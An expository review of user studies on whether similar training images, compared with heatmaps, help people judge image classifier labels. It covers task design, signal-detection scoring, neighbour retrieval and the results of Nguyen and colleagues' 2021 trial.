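# Do similar training examples help people judge an image classifier? Evidence from user studies

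## The explanations compared and the judgements users make

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. A similar-example explanation accompanies the label with a few of the pictures the program learned from, chosen because they resemble the new one. The best-known alternative is the heatmap, which marks the pixels that most influenced the label. Researchers have tested both on people, many of them paid online volunteers, to find out whether an explanation helps a person tell a right label from a wrong one.

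One such trial comes from Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). The user sees a photograph of a bird, the label "lorikeet", a confidence score, and three photographs of lorikeets from the classifier's training data, then answers Yes or No to whether the label is correct. The correct answer is No, because the bird is a bee-eater. Users who compare the photographs closely have evidence to reject the label, since bee-eaters lack the lorikeets' blue and orange pattern, but users who notice only that all four photographs show brightly coloured birds have a reason to accept it. The researchers caused this error by changing the photograph's pixels very slightly. Other trials used unaltered photographs, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly.

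### How a classifier arrives at a label

The classifiers in these studies are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers adjust the numbers using a training set, a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, until the network's labels mostly agree with the human ones. ImageNet, the collection used in the lorikeet trial, holds about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. CUB, a collection of bird photographs used in several of the studies, covers 200 species, with 5,994 pictures for training and 5,794 for testing. Users normally judge pictures that were not used in training.

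For each new picture, the network produces one number per class, and the numbers add up to one. The class with the largest number is the predicted class, and that number is usually what the user sees as the confidence score. High confidence does not guarantee a right label. In the 2021 study, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included wrong labels with a confidence of 0.8 or more and right ones with a confidence below 0.3. The meaning of the score also varies between classifiers. One classifier in Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen's *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) labels a picture by a vote among the 20 most similar training pictures. Its confidence is the share of the 20 that belong to the winning class, so two votes appear on the screen as 10%.

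Between the pixels and the label, the network computes an intermediate description of the picture, a list of numbers. In the network that Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen used, the list is 2,048 numbers long. If each list gives the coordinates of a point, all the pictures together spread out in a feature space, where distance stands for dissimilarity. Writing f(x) for the list that belongs to picture x, a common choice is the straight-line distance between two pictures:

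distance(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

In a similar-example explanation, "similar" means close together in this space, and a person may not find the two pictures alike. In the 2022 study, for example, a classifier that compares whole pictures in this way labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as "parachute". The photograph showed clouds and blue sky, as many photographs of parachutes do.

### Three kinds of explanation

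The three lorikeet photographs are the simplest kind of similar-example explanation. They are the training pictures from the predicted class that are nearest to the input. There are other rules for picking examples, and the choice of rule affects what a user can learn. All such explanations leave the user to compare the examples with the input, so here the user has to notice the blue and orange pattern without help.

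A prototype is a training image, part of one, or an average of many, that represents a class in general. It is closely related to a similar example, which is chosen because it resembles a particular input, and in practice the same picture can serve as both. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested people on classifiers that match regions of the input to prototypes in the form of small patches from training images. One of these classifiers has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species.

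A heatmap can be made for the input itself or for any other picture that the classifier has labelled. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) give the example of a photograph of a train. Red marks the pixels that supported the label "train", which lie along the rails, and blue marks pixels that counted against it. A second photograph has no train in it, but the classifier again answered "train", and the red lies on edges that look like rails. Anyone who sees both maps can guess that the network relies on rails. The guess is much harder from one map alone, because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them was important.

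GradCAM, one of the most common methods for computing heatmaps, uses the activity in a late layer of the network and how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to it. Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that makes the score of the class as high as possible. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen used both, and added a useful control, a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object in any picture without using the classifier. If users do as well with that map as with GradCAM, any benefit they get from heatmaps has little to do with how the classifier works.

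Combined explanations show similar training pictures and mark the relevant regions. In the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, the user sees up to five training pictures, with five patches marked in each to show which part of the input the classifier paired with which part of the example. The method divides the input into a grid of 49 patches and keeps the five pairs that count most. With this kind of matching, the classifier labelled the ibex correctly, mostly from the animal's own features, and the user could see this from the marked patches. Alqaraawi and colleagues instead laid heatmaps over the similar training pictures.

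Many of the experiments also include a group of users who see the classifier's label and usually its confidence score, but no explanation. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether an explanation had helped or people were already good at the task.

### What users have to do

The lorikeet trial is an accept-or-reject task. The user sees the input and the predicted label and says whether the label is correct. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets the same task with labels such as "Caspian Tern", where the wrong species can look very much like the right one. This is the most direct test of whether a person can check the classifier, because it counts how many wrong labels the user accepts. It is easier than naming the bird, since a user can reject "lorikeet" without ever having heard of bee-eaters. But a yes or no answer does not show why the user gave it. A birdwatcher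 will reject the label from memory and ignore the three photographs. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of an explanation only by comparing groups who saw different things, and even a large difference would not show that anyone had understood how the classifier works.

Kim and colleagues took two precautions against prior knowledge. They used bird species that few people can name, and they hid the names of the predicted classes. In what they call the agreement task, the participant sees one prediction with its explanation and rates it on a four-point scale, from confident that it is incorrect to confident that it is correct. Each person rates ten pictures, and according to the supplementary material for *HIVE* half of the ten predictions are wrong. The worry with this format is confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for whatever claim is in front of one. So the researchers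 added a second task in which four predictions for the same picture appear together, each with its own explanation, and the participant picks the correct one. Guessing gives 25%. The comparison makes it harder to nod a single prediction through, but it is also further from ordinary use, where people see a named label and often just one. (The terms are a trap here. Kim and colleagues call the four-way choice the distinction task, and Nguyen, Chen and colleagues use that name for accepting or rejecting one label.)

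Alqaraawi and colleagues instead asked participants to predict the classifier's output. They showed each participant a new photograph and 12 similar training pictures with known classifier results: six in which the classifier had correctly detected, for example, a cat, three in which it had missed one, and three in which it had detected a cat that was not there. The participant then predicted whether it would detect a cat in the new photograph, named features the classifier seemed sensitive to, and rated their confidence.

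In this task, users try to predict the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, a user who predicted "cat" is scored as correct. The instructions in *VisionLogic* (2025) tell participants to attend to how the AI behaves and set aside their own view of the correct answer. Participants first study pictures with explanations and the AI's predictions, then predict its answers from pictures alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a similar design but uses graphs of measurements over time instead of photographs. Its participants complete 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The score is the share of test predictions that match the AI's answer. It measures simulatability, meaning how well a user can predict the classifier's answers.

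A good score can show that the user has picked up some regularity in the classifier's behaviour. But when a classifier is right 90% of the time, a user who ignores the explanations and just names what is in the picture will also predict its answer correctly 90% of the time. To tell whether users understand the classifier, we therefore need to look at how well they predict its mistakes.

Success at prediction does not carry over to decisions either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI explained its answer by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Some participants predicted the AI's answer, while others gave their own answer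 with the AI's as advice. Those who predicted trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, but those who decided for themselves trusted it more when it listed ingredients, so a designer who had run only the prediction study would have picked the explanation that the deciders trusted less.

Many studies also collect ratings. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their participants did not know. For each digit, participants saw the classifier's prediction and three training examples, then rated on five-point scales how correct the prediction was and how helpful the examples were. At the end, they completed a questionnaire on trust and satisfaction. Rating a prediction's correctness is nearly the same as accepting or rejecting it, and Ford and Keane also converted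 these ratings into right and wrong judgements. Helpfulness and trust ratings, however, measure how people feel about a system rather than what they do with it. The deciders in the food experiment recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates, but still preferred and trusted the ingredient lists.

A trust rating should show trust calibration, which is how well the amount users trust or follow the classifier matches how often it is right. More trust is an improvement only when users had trusted the classifier too little.

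The task closest to professional practice is to make one's own diagnosis with the classifier's help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study of this kind by Chanda and colleagues, in which 116 clinicians each looked at 15 images of skin lesions and decided between melanoma and a harmless mole. They judged the images first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and an explanation in words and highlighted regions. This gives the team accuracy, meaning the accuracy of a person's final decisions when working with the classifier's output, which can be compared directly with the accuracy of the clinician alone and of the AI alone. Because each clinician had first answered unaided, the researchers could also see who changed their mind. However, the order was fixed, so by the third round the clinicians had already seen the lesions twice,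 and part of any change could come from that.

Rejecting one of two possible diagnoses amounts to choosing the other, but a user who rejects one of 200 bird species still hasn't identified the bird. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen use "team accuracy" to mean the share of Yes and No answers that are correct, not the share of birds correctly named.

### Scoring the answers

Two rates describe a user, or a group of users, in an accept-or-reject task. Let H be the share of correct labels that they accept and F the share of wrong labels that they accept. Error detection is then 1 − F, the share of wrong labels that they reject. F itself measures over-reliance, accepting the classifier's answer when it is wrong. If the classifier is right with probability p, then

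accuracy = p × (acceptance of correct labels) + (1 − p) × (rejection of wrong labels) = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

A hypothetical user accepts 90% of the correct labels and rejects 30% of the wrong ones, so H is 0.9 and F is 0.7. On a test in which half the labels are wrong, the user's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the same user's accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, even though the user is no better at judging labels. That is still below the 80% that someone would score by accepting every label without looking at the picture.

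Accepting every label gives an accuracy of p. Our user does better only if they reject more wrong labels than right ones, so (1 − p) × 0.3 must exceed p × 0.1, which holds when p is below 0.75. If the classifier is more accurate than that, this user's checking does more harm than good, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The mix of right and wrong labels in an experiment therefore has a large effect on the published accuracy.

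A confidence threshold is a harder baseline to beat than accepting every label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had a computer accept every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 and reject the rest. On ImageNet, this rule gave the right verdict for 80.79% of the pictures, while accepting every label would have been right for only about 73%. A person improves on the confidence score only if they are right more often than this rule.

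A single accuracy figure mixes two things: how well the user can tell right labels from wrong ones, and how ready the user is to say Yes. Signal detection theory, a body of methods from the psychology of perception, separates them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who watch for errors by an AI. The idea is that each label gives the user an impression of how well it fits the picture. The impressions vary from trial to trial along a bell curve, and they are stronger on average for correct labels. The user accepts whenever the impression passes some threshold. From the two acceptance rates one can work back to the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold:

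d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. d′ measures how well the user can tell correct labels from wrong ones, with 0 meaning no ability. c measures the user's general readiness to accept labels, with negative values meaning a leaning towards Yes and positive values a leaning towards No. For the invented user, d′ is 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.76, and c is about −0.90, which means the user discriminates weakly and accepts very readily.

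Other invented users show how far accuracy can drift from ability.

| User | Accepts correct labels | Rejects wrong labels | Accuracy when half the labels are right | Accuracy when 80% are right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 90% | 30% | 60% | 78% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| An even-handed user | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |
| One who cannot tell | 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% | 0 | −1.28 |
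| One who accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% | undefined | undefined |

The even-handed user has practically the same ability as the original one, yet scores higher on one test and 13 points lower on the other. The user who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones at all still reaches 74% with the better classifier. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, makes the same point with a memory test for faces, where one participant gets 84% correct and another 74%, although d′ is 2.0 for both. A better threshold would also help our user very little. Under the same bell-curve model, with a d′ of 0.76 and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the best threshold gives an accuracy of about 80.4%, compared with 80% for accepting every prediction. To be useful as a check on that classifier, the user would have to get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and an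 explanation that only made them more cautious or more trusting would not be enough.

Trust calibration also needs care because a user's overall acceptance rate can be close to the classifier's accuracy even when the user accepts most of its errors. With the classifier that is right 80% of the time, the invented user accepts 86% of all labels and 70% of the wrong ones.

Both formulas assume that the bell curves for correct and wrong labels are equally wide, but Wixted notes that this is often untrue of real data. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of trials of that kind. For a participant who sees 25 wrong labels and rejects them all, F becomes 0.02. Individual scores are rough in tests as short as the agreement task of Kim and colleagues,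 where each person sees only five wrong labels and rejecting them all would give an F of 0.10 and a noticeably lower d′.

Values of d′ from two papers are comparable only if both papers define H and F the same way. Berger and colleagues use the same two formulas but count only the cases in which the person's first answer disagreed with the AI's. Their H is the share of those cases in which the person gave way to an AI that was right, and their F is the share in which the person gave way to one that was wrong. Easy cases on which the person and the AI agree from the start raise H in an ordinary accept-or-reject study, but Berger and colleagues' H excludes them.

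## How similar training images are chosen

To find similar examples, software first runs every training image through the network and stores the list of numbers the network produces for each one. When a new picture arrives, the software computes its list in the same way, measures its distance to the stored lists, and displays the few training images whose lists are closest. The designer chooses which stage of the network supplies the numbers, how to measure distance, and which training images may appear.

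Searching for similar training images takes little computing time. In their 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues prepared ImageNet's training images in less than 90 minutes on one graphics processor, and the stored lists took up 9.8 gigabytes. Searching for neighbours and labelling 1,000 new pictures then took about 17 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the ordinary network to label them.

### Layers and distances

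A network processes a picture in stages called layers, and each layer produces its own list of numbers. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) retrieved neighbours for a photograph of a blue car from different layers of one network. The earliest layers returned pictures with the same blue and white colours but little resemblance in shape. Middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet, headlights and tyres. The deepest layers returned vehicles in general, a few of which looked quite unlike the original photograph.

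User studies mostly use features from the end of the network. Nguyen and colleagues compared four layers in a pilot study for the lorikeet trial and found the last one most effective.

To see how the distance measure and the choice of eligible images affect which images are selected, suppose a network describes each image with only two numbers. The input is at (0, 0). Class A has training images at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 0), class B at (0, −0.5) and (−3, 0), and class C at (−1.5, 0). The network predicts class A for the input. The nearest training image by straight-line (L2) distance is the class B image at (0, −0.5).

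The main alternative is cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two lists as seen from the origin:

cosine distance(x, y) = 1 − f(x)·f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

Cosine distance has no value for an input at (0, 0), because a list of zeros has no direction. Adding 5 to every first coordinate moves the input to (5, 0) and leaves all the L2 distances unchanged. Four of the six training images now lie in the same direction as the input, so their cosine distance from it is 0. One of them is the A image originally at (4, 0), which is the farthest by L2. The B image that is nearest by L2 ranks fifth by cosine distance. Real feature spaces rarely produce such a reversal. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) note in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* that cosine and L2 distance performed similarly in earlier comparisons.

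### Which images are eligible

The pool, the set of training images that may appear, makes a larger difference. The table again uses the original coordinates and L2 distance, and shows the three images a user would see under each of three rules.

| Training image | Class | Distance | Whole training set | Predicted class only | One per probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.5) | B | 0.5 | shown | | shown |
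| (1, 0) | A | 1 | shown | shown | shown |
| (−1.5, 0) | C | 1.5 | shown | | shown |
| (0, 2) | A | 2 | | shown | |
| (−3, 0) | B | 3 | | | |
| (4, 0) | A | 4 | | shown | |

The predicted-class rule, which Nguyen and colleagues used in the lorikeet trial, leaves out the nearest image and fills the third place with an A image eight times as far away. The user can't tell how much farther away that image is unless the designer also displays the distances. When the predicted label is wrong, the rule still shows only images with that label, so unless some training images are mislabelled, the user never sees the input beside an example of its true class.

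Here, searching the whole training set gives the same three images as taking one image per probable class, but only because the three nearest images happen to belong to three classes. If the second B image were at (−0.8, 0), searching the whole set would return two images from B, one from A and none from C. Taking one image per probable class would still return one from each.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues rank the classes by the network's probabilities and take the nearest training image from each of the top few. This method depends on the true class being among them, which it usually is. On CUB, a classifier's ten most probable species included the right one for 98.63% of the pictures. Users who saw one image from each of five species judged labels more accurately than users who saw five images of the predicted species. A designer can also ignore nearness. Ford and Keane picked typical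 images of the predicted class, which helped their participants catch errors.

### Images that vote and images fetched afterwards

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by finding the k nearest images in the whole training set and counting each as one vote for its class. In the example, the input is labelled B with k = 1. With k = 3 there is a three-way tie, and with k = 4 the label is A, by two votes to one each for B and C. Someone who sees those four images with their labels can check the count and see what would have changed the result. For example, if the image at (0, 2) had been labelled B, the input would have been labelled B too.

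Replacing a network's final step with a vote of this kind lowers accuracy only slightly. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the 20-vote classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 study was right 74.62% of the time, compared with 75.00% for the network that supplied its features. Dong and colleagues matched the original network's accuracy, but only with features from well-chosen layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell sharply at layer 15 of their network and recovered at layer 16. The number of voters affected accuracy much less than the choice of layer.

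Researchers have traditionally regarded k-nearest-neighbour classifiers as inherently interpretable, because a small set of training cases determines the answer. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) argues that when each case consists of very many numbers, the neighbours may be too complex for a person to interpret. With images, users can check the vote among the neighbours, but they also can't check the distances used to select those neighbours, because the distances are computed from thousands of unnamed features.

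In the lorikeet trial the order was reversed, and an ordinary network chose the label before the software fetched the three photographs. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, point out that adding examples afterwards has the advantage of working with an existing network without changing its accuracy. The weakness is that the label would have been the same whichever photographs the software fetched.

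### Twin systems

Ordinary distance gives every feature equal weight, including those that hardly affect the label. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative called a twin system, which pairs a neural network with a separate nearest-neighbour program that uses the same training data. The network supplies the label, and the nearest-neighbour program looks for training examples that resemble the input in the features that contributed to that label.

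To score a class, the network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products:

score of A = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + constant

Each product is one feature's contribution to the score. The twin system measures distance between lists of contributions instead of lists of features, so a feature with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the distance. Suppose the two weights for class A in the example are 1 and 4. The A images at (1, 0) and (4, 0) stay at distances 1 and 4, but the one at (0, 2) goes from distance 2 to distance 8. A user who is shown two A images would now see (1, 0) and (4, 0), whereas plain L2 distance would have picked (1, 0) and (0, 2).

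Similar training images can reveal the source of a mistake. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of twin systems, describes a handwritten 6 that a network read as 0. Its neighbours were training images labelled 0 that looked like sixes.

Other methods go further and split the score itself among the training images. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, describe one called representer points, which retrains the network's last layer in such a way that

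score of A = Σ αᵢ f(xᵢ)·f(x)

where the sum runs over all training images xᵢ. An image with a positive αᵢ counts for class A when the input resembles it, and one with a negative αᵢ counts against. In effect, every training image has a weighted vote. Yolcu and colleagues' own method gives most images a weight of zero, so that a short list can account for the whole score. The price is that the account is exact only for the network with the new last layer, which may not behave quite like the original.

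### Do the images reflect the classifier's reasoning?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the classifier reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces the person who sees it. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) reports minimum tests of both on images, text and tables of data.

The faithfulness test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for heatmaps, ranks all the training images by similarity to an input, once using the trained network and once using a network with random weights. A method fails if the two rankings are very similar, because its rankings then depend little on what the network has learned. Hanawa and colleagues devised the two plausibility tests, which use only the top-ranked image. In the first, that image must belong to the predicted class. For the second, the researchers randomly merged the original classes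 into two large ones and retrained the network. They then checked whether the top-ranked image for a correctly classified cat, for example, was another cat and not just another member of the same large class.

| Measure of similarity | Random-network test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance between pixels | failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| L2 distance, last layer | passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
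| Cosine, last layer | passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all layers together | failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine between gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The winning measure compares the gradients of two images. An image's gradient lists how the network's error on that image would respond to a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers. Two images therefore count as similar if learning from them would shift those numbers in the same direction. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure, but the 99.6% is less impressive than it looks because the formula favours the predicted class from the start. It computes the input image's gradient as if the predicted label were correct, and the researchers' own analysis shows that sharing a label raises the similarity.

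A search restricted to the predicted class would always pass the same-class test, whether or not the prediction is right. In the coordinate example, a search of the whole training set fails the test because the nearest image is a B, even though that image is the best reason the user has to doubt the label. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people who read "this is a cat because it resembles a dog" will lose faith in a sound prediction. That worry is fair when the prediction is right, but the user needs to see the dog when the prediction is wrong.

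Passing the random-network test shows only that the trained network makes some difference to the ranking. Failing it may not be conclusive either, because some agreement between a trained and a random network may reflect real properties of the data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used networks with random weights to score the importance of training images, and some of the scores, particularly those from a method called TRAK, were still informative about the effects of training.

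### Influence and retraining

"Which training images did this label depend on?" is a different question from which ones lie nearby. The direct way to answer it is to remove an image, train the network again and see whether the output changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence(x, y) = g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(y)

Here g is the gradient, and H describes how the error over the whole training set curves as the network's parameters change. A large value means that removing training image y would noticeably increase the error on x.

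Influence functions score poorly in the table because their formula multiplies the lengths of the two gradients as well as comparing their directions, so a training image with an extremely long gradient can rank first for inputs it barely resembles. With H left out for simplicity, a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.1 gives 5, while one of length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 gives 1.8. Hanawa and colleagues found that the same few images kept appearing, whatever the class of the input. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) shows more appealing results, such as a handwritten 0 whose most influential images were other well-formed zeros and the occasional 6, but these are examples for people to look at, so they show only plausibility, meaning that the chosen images look right.

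*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods by retraining networks on many random subsets of the training data. It used each method's scores to predict how the output for a given picture would vary across subsets, then compared the predictions with the actual outputs. Neither similarity in feature space nor influence functions predicted the changes well.

Singla and colleagues got a more favourable result by removing images selectively. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they removed the most similar training images of the same class and retrained until the network got the picture wrong. Removing fewer than 500 images was enough to cause an error on 23% of the test pictures, and removing up to 1,280 was enough for 55%. With TRAK, using 20 trained networks, the figures were 16% and 28%. Changing labels had a stronger effect than removing images. Fewer than 30 wrong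 labels among the similar images were enough to cause an error on 47% of the pictures.

So similar images do affect the label, but mostly in groups of hundreds, and the three on a user's screen are a tiny sample of them. Singla and colleagues got their best results when they measured similarity using features from a separate network trained without labels. Features from a network trained with labels, as ordinary classifiers are, did worse. The images that best predict the effect of retraining may therefore not be the ones closest to the input in the classifier's own features.

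Two papers on other kinds of model distinguish similarity from influence on the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves similar training texts and states that they show what the model represents as similar, without claiming that they caused the output. *GUDA* (2026), on image generators, found that similarity was sometimes competitive at ranking groups of training images by importance but usually weaker at identifying the most important group. This weakness matters for explanations that can show only a few images.

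### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation can accurately reflect how a model works without helping the people who use it. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, treats faithfulness and usefulness to clinicians as separate things to test. It describes a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but also seeing its prototype explanation did not reduce the error significantly further.

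An image can also help people judge a label without having anything to do with the classifier. For example, a field guide's photograph of a lorikeet could help someone reject the label "lorikeet" for a bee-eater. The 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues partly allowed for this. Before each question, all participants, including those who got no explanation, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images that the network had correctly and confidently assigned to it. Any advantage for the group shown similar examples was therefore over people who had also seen what the predicted class looks like.

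## Similar images compared with heatmaps in accept-or-reject studies

The trial with the bee-eater and the lorikeets comes from the main direct comparison of similar images and heatmaps. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues collected usable answers from 320 lay users and 11 machine-learning researchers. Of the lay users, 161 judged labels for ImageNet pictures, which range from animals to household objects, and 159 judged labels for Stanford Dogs, the part of ImageNet that covers 120 dog breeds. One network, ResNet-34, produced all the labels.

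Each user was in one of five groups of 30 to 35 people. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted label and its confidence score, and one group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, made by GradCAM for one group, by Extremal Perturbation for another, and by the control program, which does not use the classifier, for the third. The fifth group also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the input.

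Users practised on five questions with feedback and then answered 40 without it. Ten of the 40 had obvious answers and served as attention checks. The researchers excluded users who missed any of these on ImageNet or more than two on Dogs. The other 30 answers made up each user's score.

For each collection, the scored questions came from a pool of 450 pictures. The network had labelled 150 of them correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them to make the network mislabel them, as with the bee-eater photograph. Two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, so a user who always answered No would have scored about 67%.

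### Accuracy with each explanation

| What users saw besides the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Score and GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Score and classifier-independent heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Score and three similar images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, users with similar images scored 3.5 points higher than users with GradCAM, or about one more right answer in 30. They scored significantly higher than both the GradCAM group and the group with the classifier-independent heatmap (p < 0.035). The researchers did not report a significant advantage over Extremal Perturbation or over the confidence score alone. The comparison with the confidence score alone would show whether similar images help at all. Five groups make ten pairs to compare, and a strict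 correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. A 2022 study by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen did not replicate the result, as users without explanations did best on ImageNet.

On Dogs, users who saw similar images scored significantly lower than users who saw only the confidence score and users who saw the classifier-independent heatmap (p < 0.024). Users of Extremal Perturbation also scored significantly lower than those two groups. GradCAM users did not differ significantly from any other group, so the study does not show that GradCAM is better than similar images for judging dog breeds. All five groups scored below the 67% they could have got by always answering No. The ranking also depends on the mix of pictures, and reweighting the unaltered pictures to match their natural frequencies reverses it in favour of similar images.

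On unaltered ImageNet pictures, users shown similar images accepted 89.28% of the correct labels and rejected 63.33% of the wrong ones, compared with 85.62% and 60.80% for users shown only the confidence score. The d′ score, which measures how well users tell correct labels from wrong ones, was about 1.58 with similar images, 1.47 with GradCAM and 1.34 with the confidence score alone. These d′ values are rough because they pool all the users in a group, but they suggest that similar images made people slightly better at judging labels for everyday objects.

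On unaltered Dogs pictures, users with similar images accepted more of the correct labels than the confidence-only group (79.56% against 75.14%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (33.01% against 41.71%). Their d′ was about 0.39, compared with 0.47. Their overall accuracy was lower mostly because they said Yes more readily in a test where most labels were wrong.

The machine-learning researchers, all doctoral students or postdocs, judged only ImageNet pictures. Six of them used similar images and averaged 76.67%, and five used GradCAM and averaged 68.00%. The paper calls similar images significantly more useful to experts, but a t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09. The study had no expert group without an explanation. It also recruited experts who already knew the kind of method they would use, so the two groups may have differed in other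 ways. The experts did about as well as the lay users when both had similar images, and worse when both had GradCAM.

### Why similar images might reveal more

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a heatmap often marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong. A patch of red over the bee-eater fits both "bee-eater" and "lorikeet", but photographs of lorikeets can reveal the mismatch. Users also caught the network confusing an African chameleon with a walking stick, an insect that looks like a twig, when they saw similar images but not when they saw GradCAM heatmaps.

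Similar images can also help users accept a correct label that looks doubtful. In one picture, African hunting dogs were partly hidden, but the training images showed such dogs close up. For a picture labelled "cauldron", the search found a training image of a very similar scene with the same man. For one labelled "car wheel", it found a photograph of a car with that label. In the last two cases, the user learns how ImageNet's labellers used a word, which helps in answering the question but has little to do with how the network reached its answer.

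The researchers had sorted the unaltered pictures by confidence, which allows a test of this account. "Easy" pictures are those the network labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8 or incorrectly with a confidence below 0.3. "Hard" pictures are those it labelled correctly with low confidence or incorrectly with high confidence. "Medium" pictures have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows how often users answered correctly on ImageNet, which for a wrong label means rejecting it.

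| Group | Easy, correct | Easy, wrong | Medium, correct | Medium, wrong | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 92.23% | 78.64% | 88.78% | 59.22% | 75.51% | 43.16% |
| GradCAM | 98.02% | 77.57% | 90.38% | 60.38% | 78.79% | 40.19% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 97.14% | 86.41% | 84.11% | 58.18% | 78.64% | 37.38% |
| Classifier-independent | 95.69% | 82.57% | 88.60% | 55.65% | 66.96% | 43.75% |
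| Similar images | 96.64% | 88.60% | 86.84% | 54.95% | 83.93% | 44.76% |

Each figure rests on only about 100 answers, so even a ten-point gap could be due to chance. With that caveat, the results fit the account in two columns, as users with similar images rejected the most easy errors and accepted the most hard but correct labels. Some heatmaps were also informative about the easy errors. Extremal Perturbation came within about two points of similar images, and even the map that ignores the classifier did better than GradCAM.

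The results for hard errors are the most worrying. Similar images raised detection of these errors by only 1.6 points over the confidence score alone, and users still accepted more than half of them. A simple confidence threshold would also miss these errors, so this is where a human check would be most useful.

On medium errors, the group with similar images had the lowest score. The researchers reviewed the misclassified pictures that this group got wrong and judged that about 63% had a debatable official label. One picture showed a large spider, but its official label was "spider web". Some of these users may have been marked wrong for a sensible answer. Other mistakes involved classes that are hard to tell apart, such as Cardigan and Pembroke corgis.

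On adversarial ImageNet pictures, users with similar images rejected 75.07% of the false labels, about four percentage points more than with the confidence score alone. The altered pixels usually changed the label to a related class, such as from barracouta to tench, and training images of tench show a different skin pattern. On adversarial Dogs pictures, the confidence score alone worked best. When the network labeled a collie a Shetland sheepdog, the similar images showed dogs that looked almost the same as the collie, so users had little reason to reject the label. The advantage of similar images therefore depends on whether an untrained person can see a difference between the classes.

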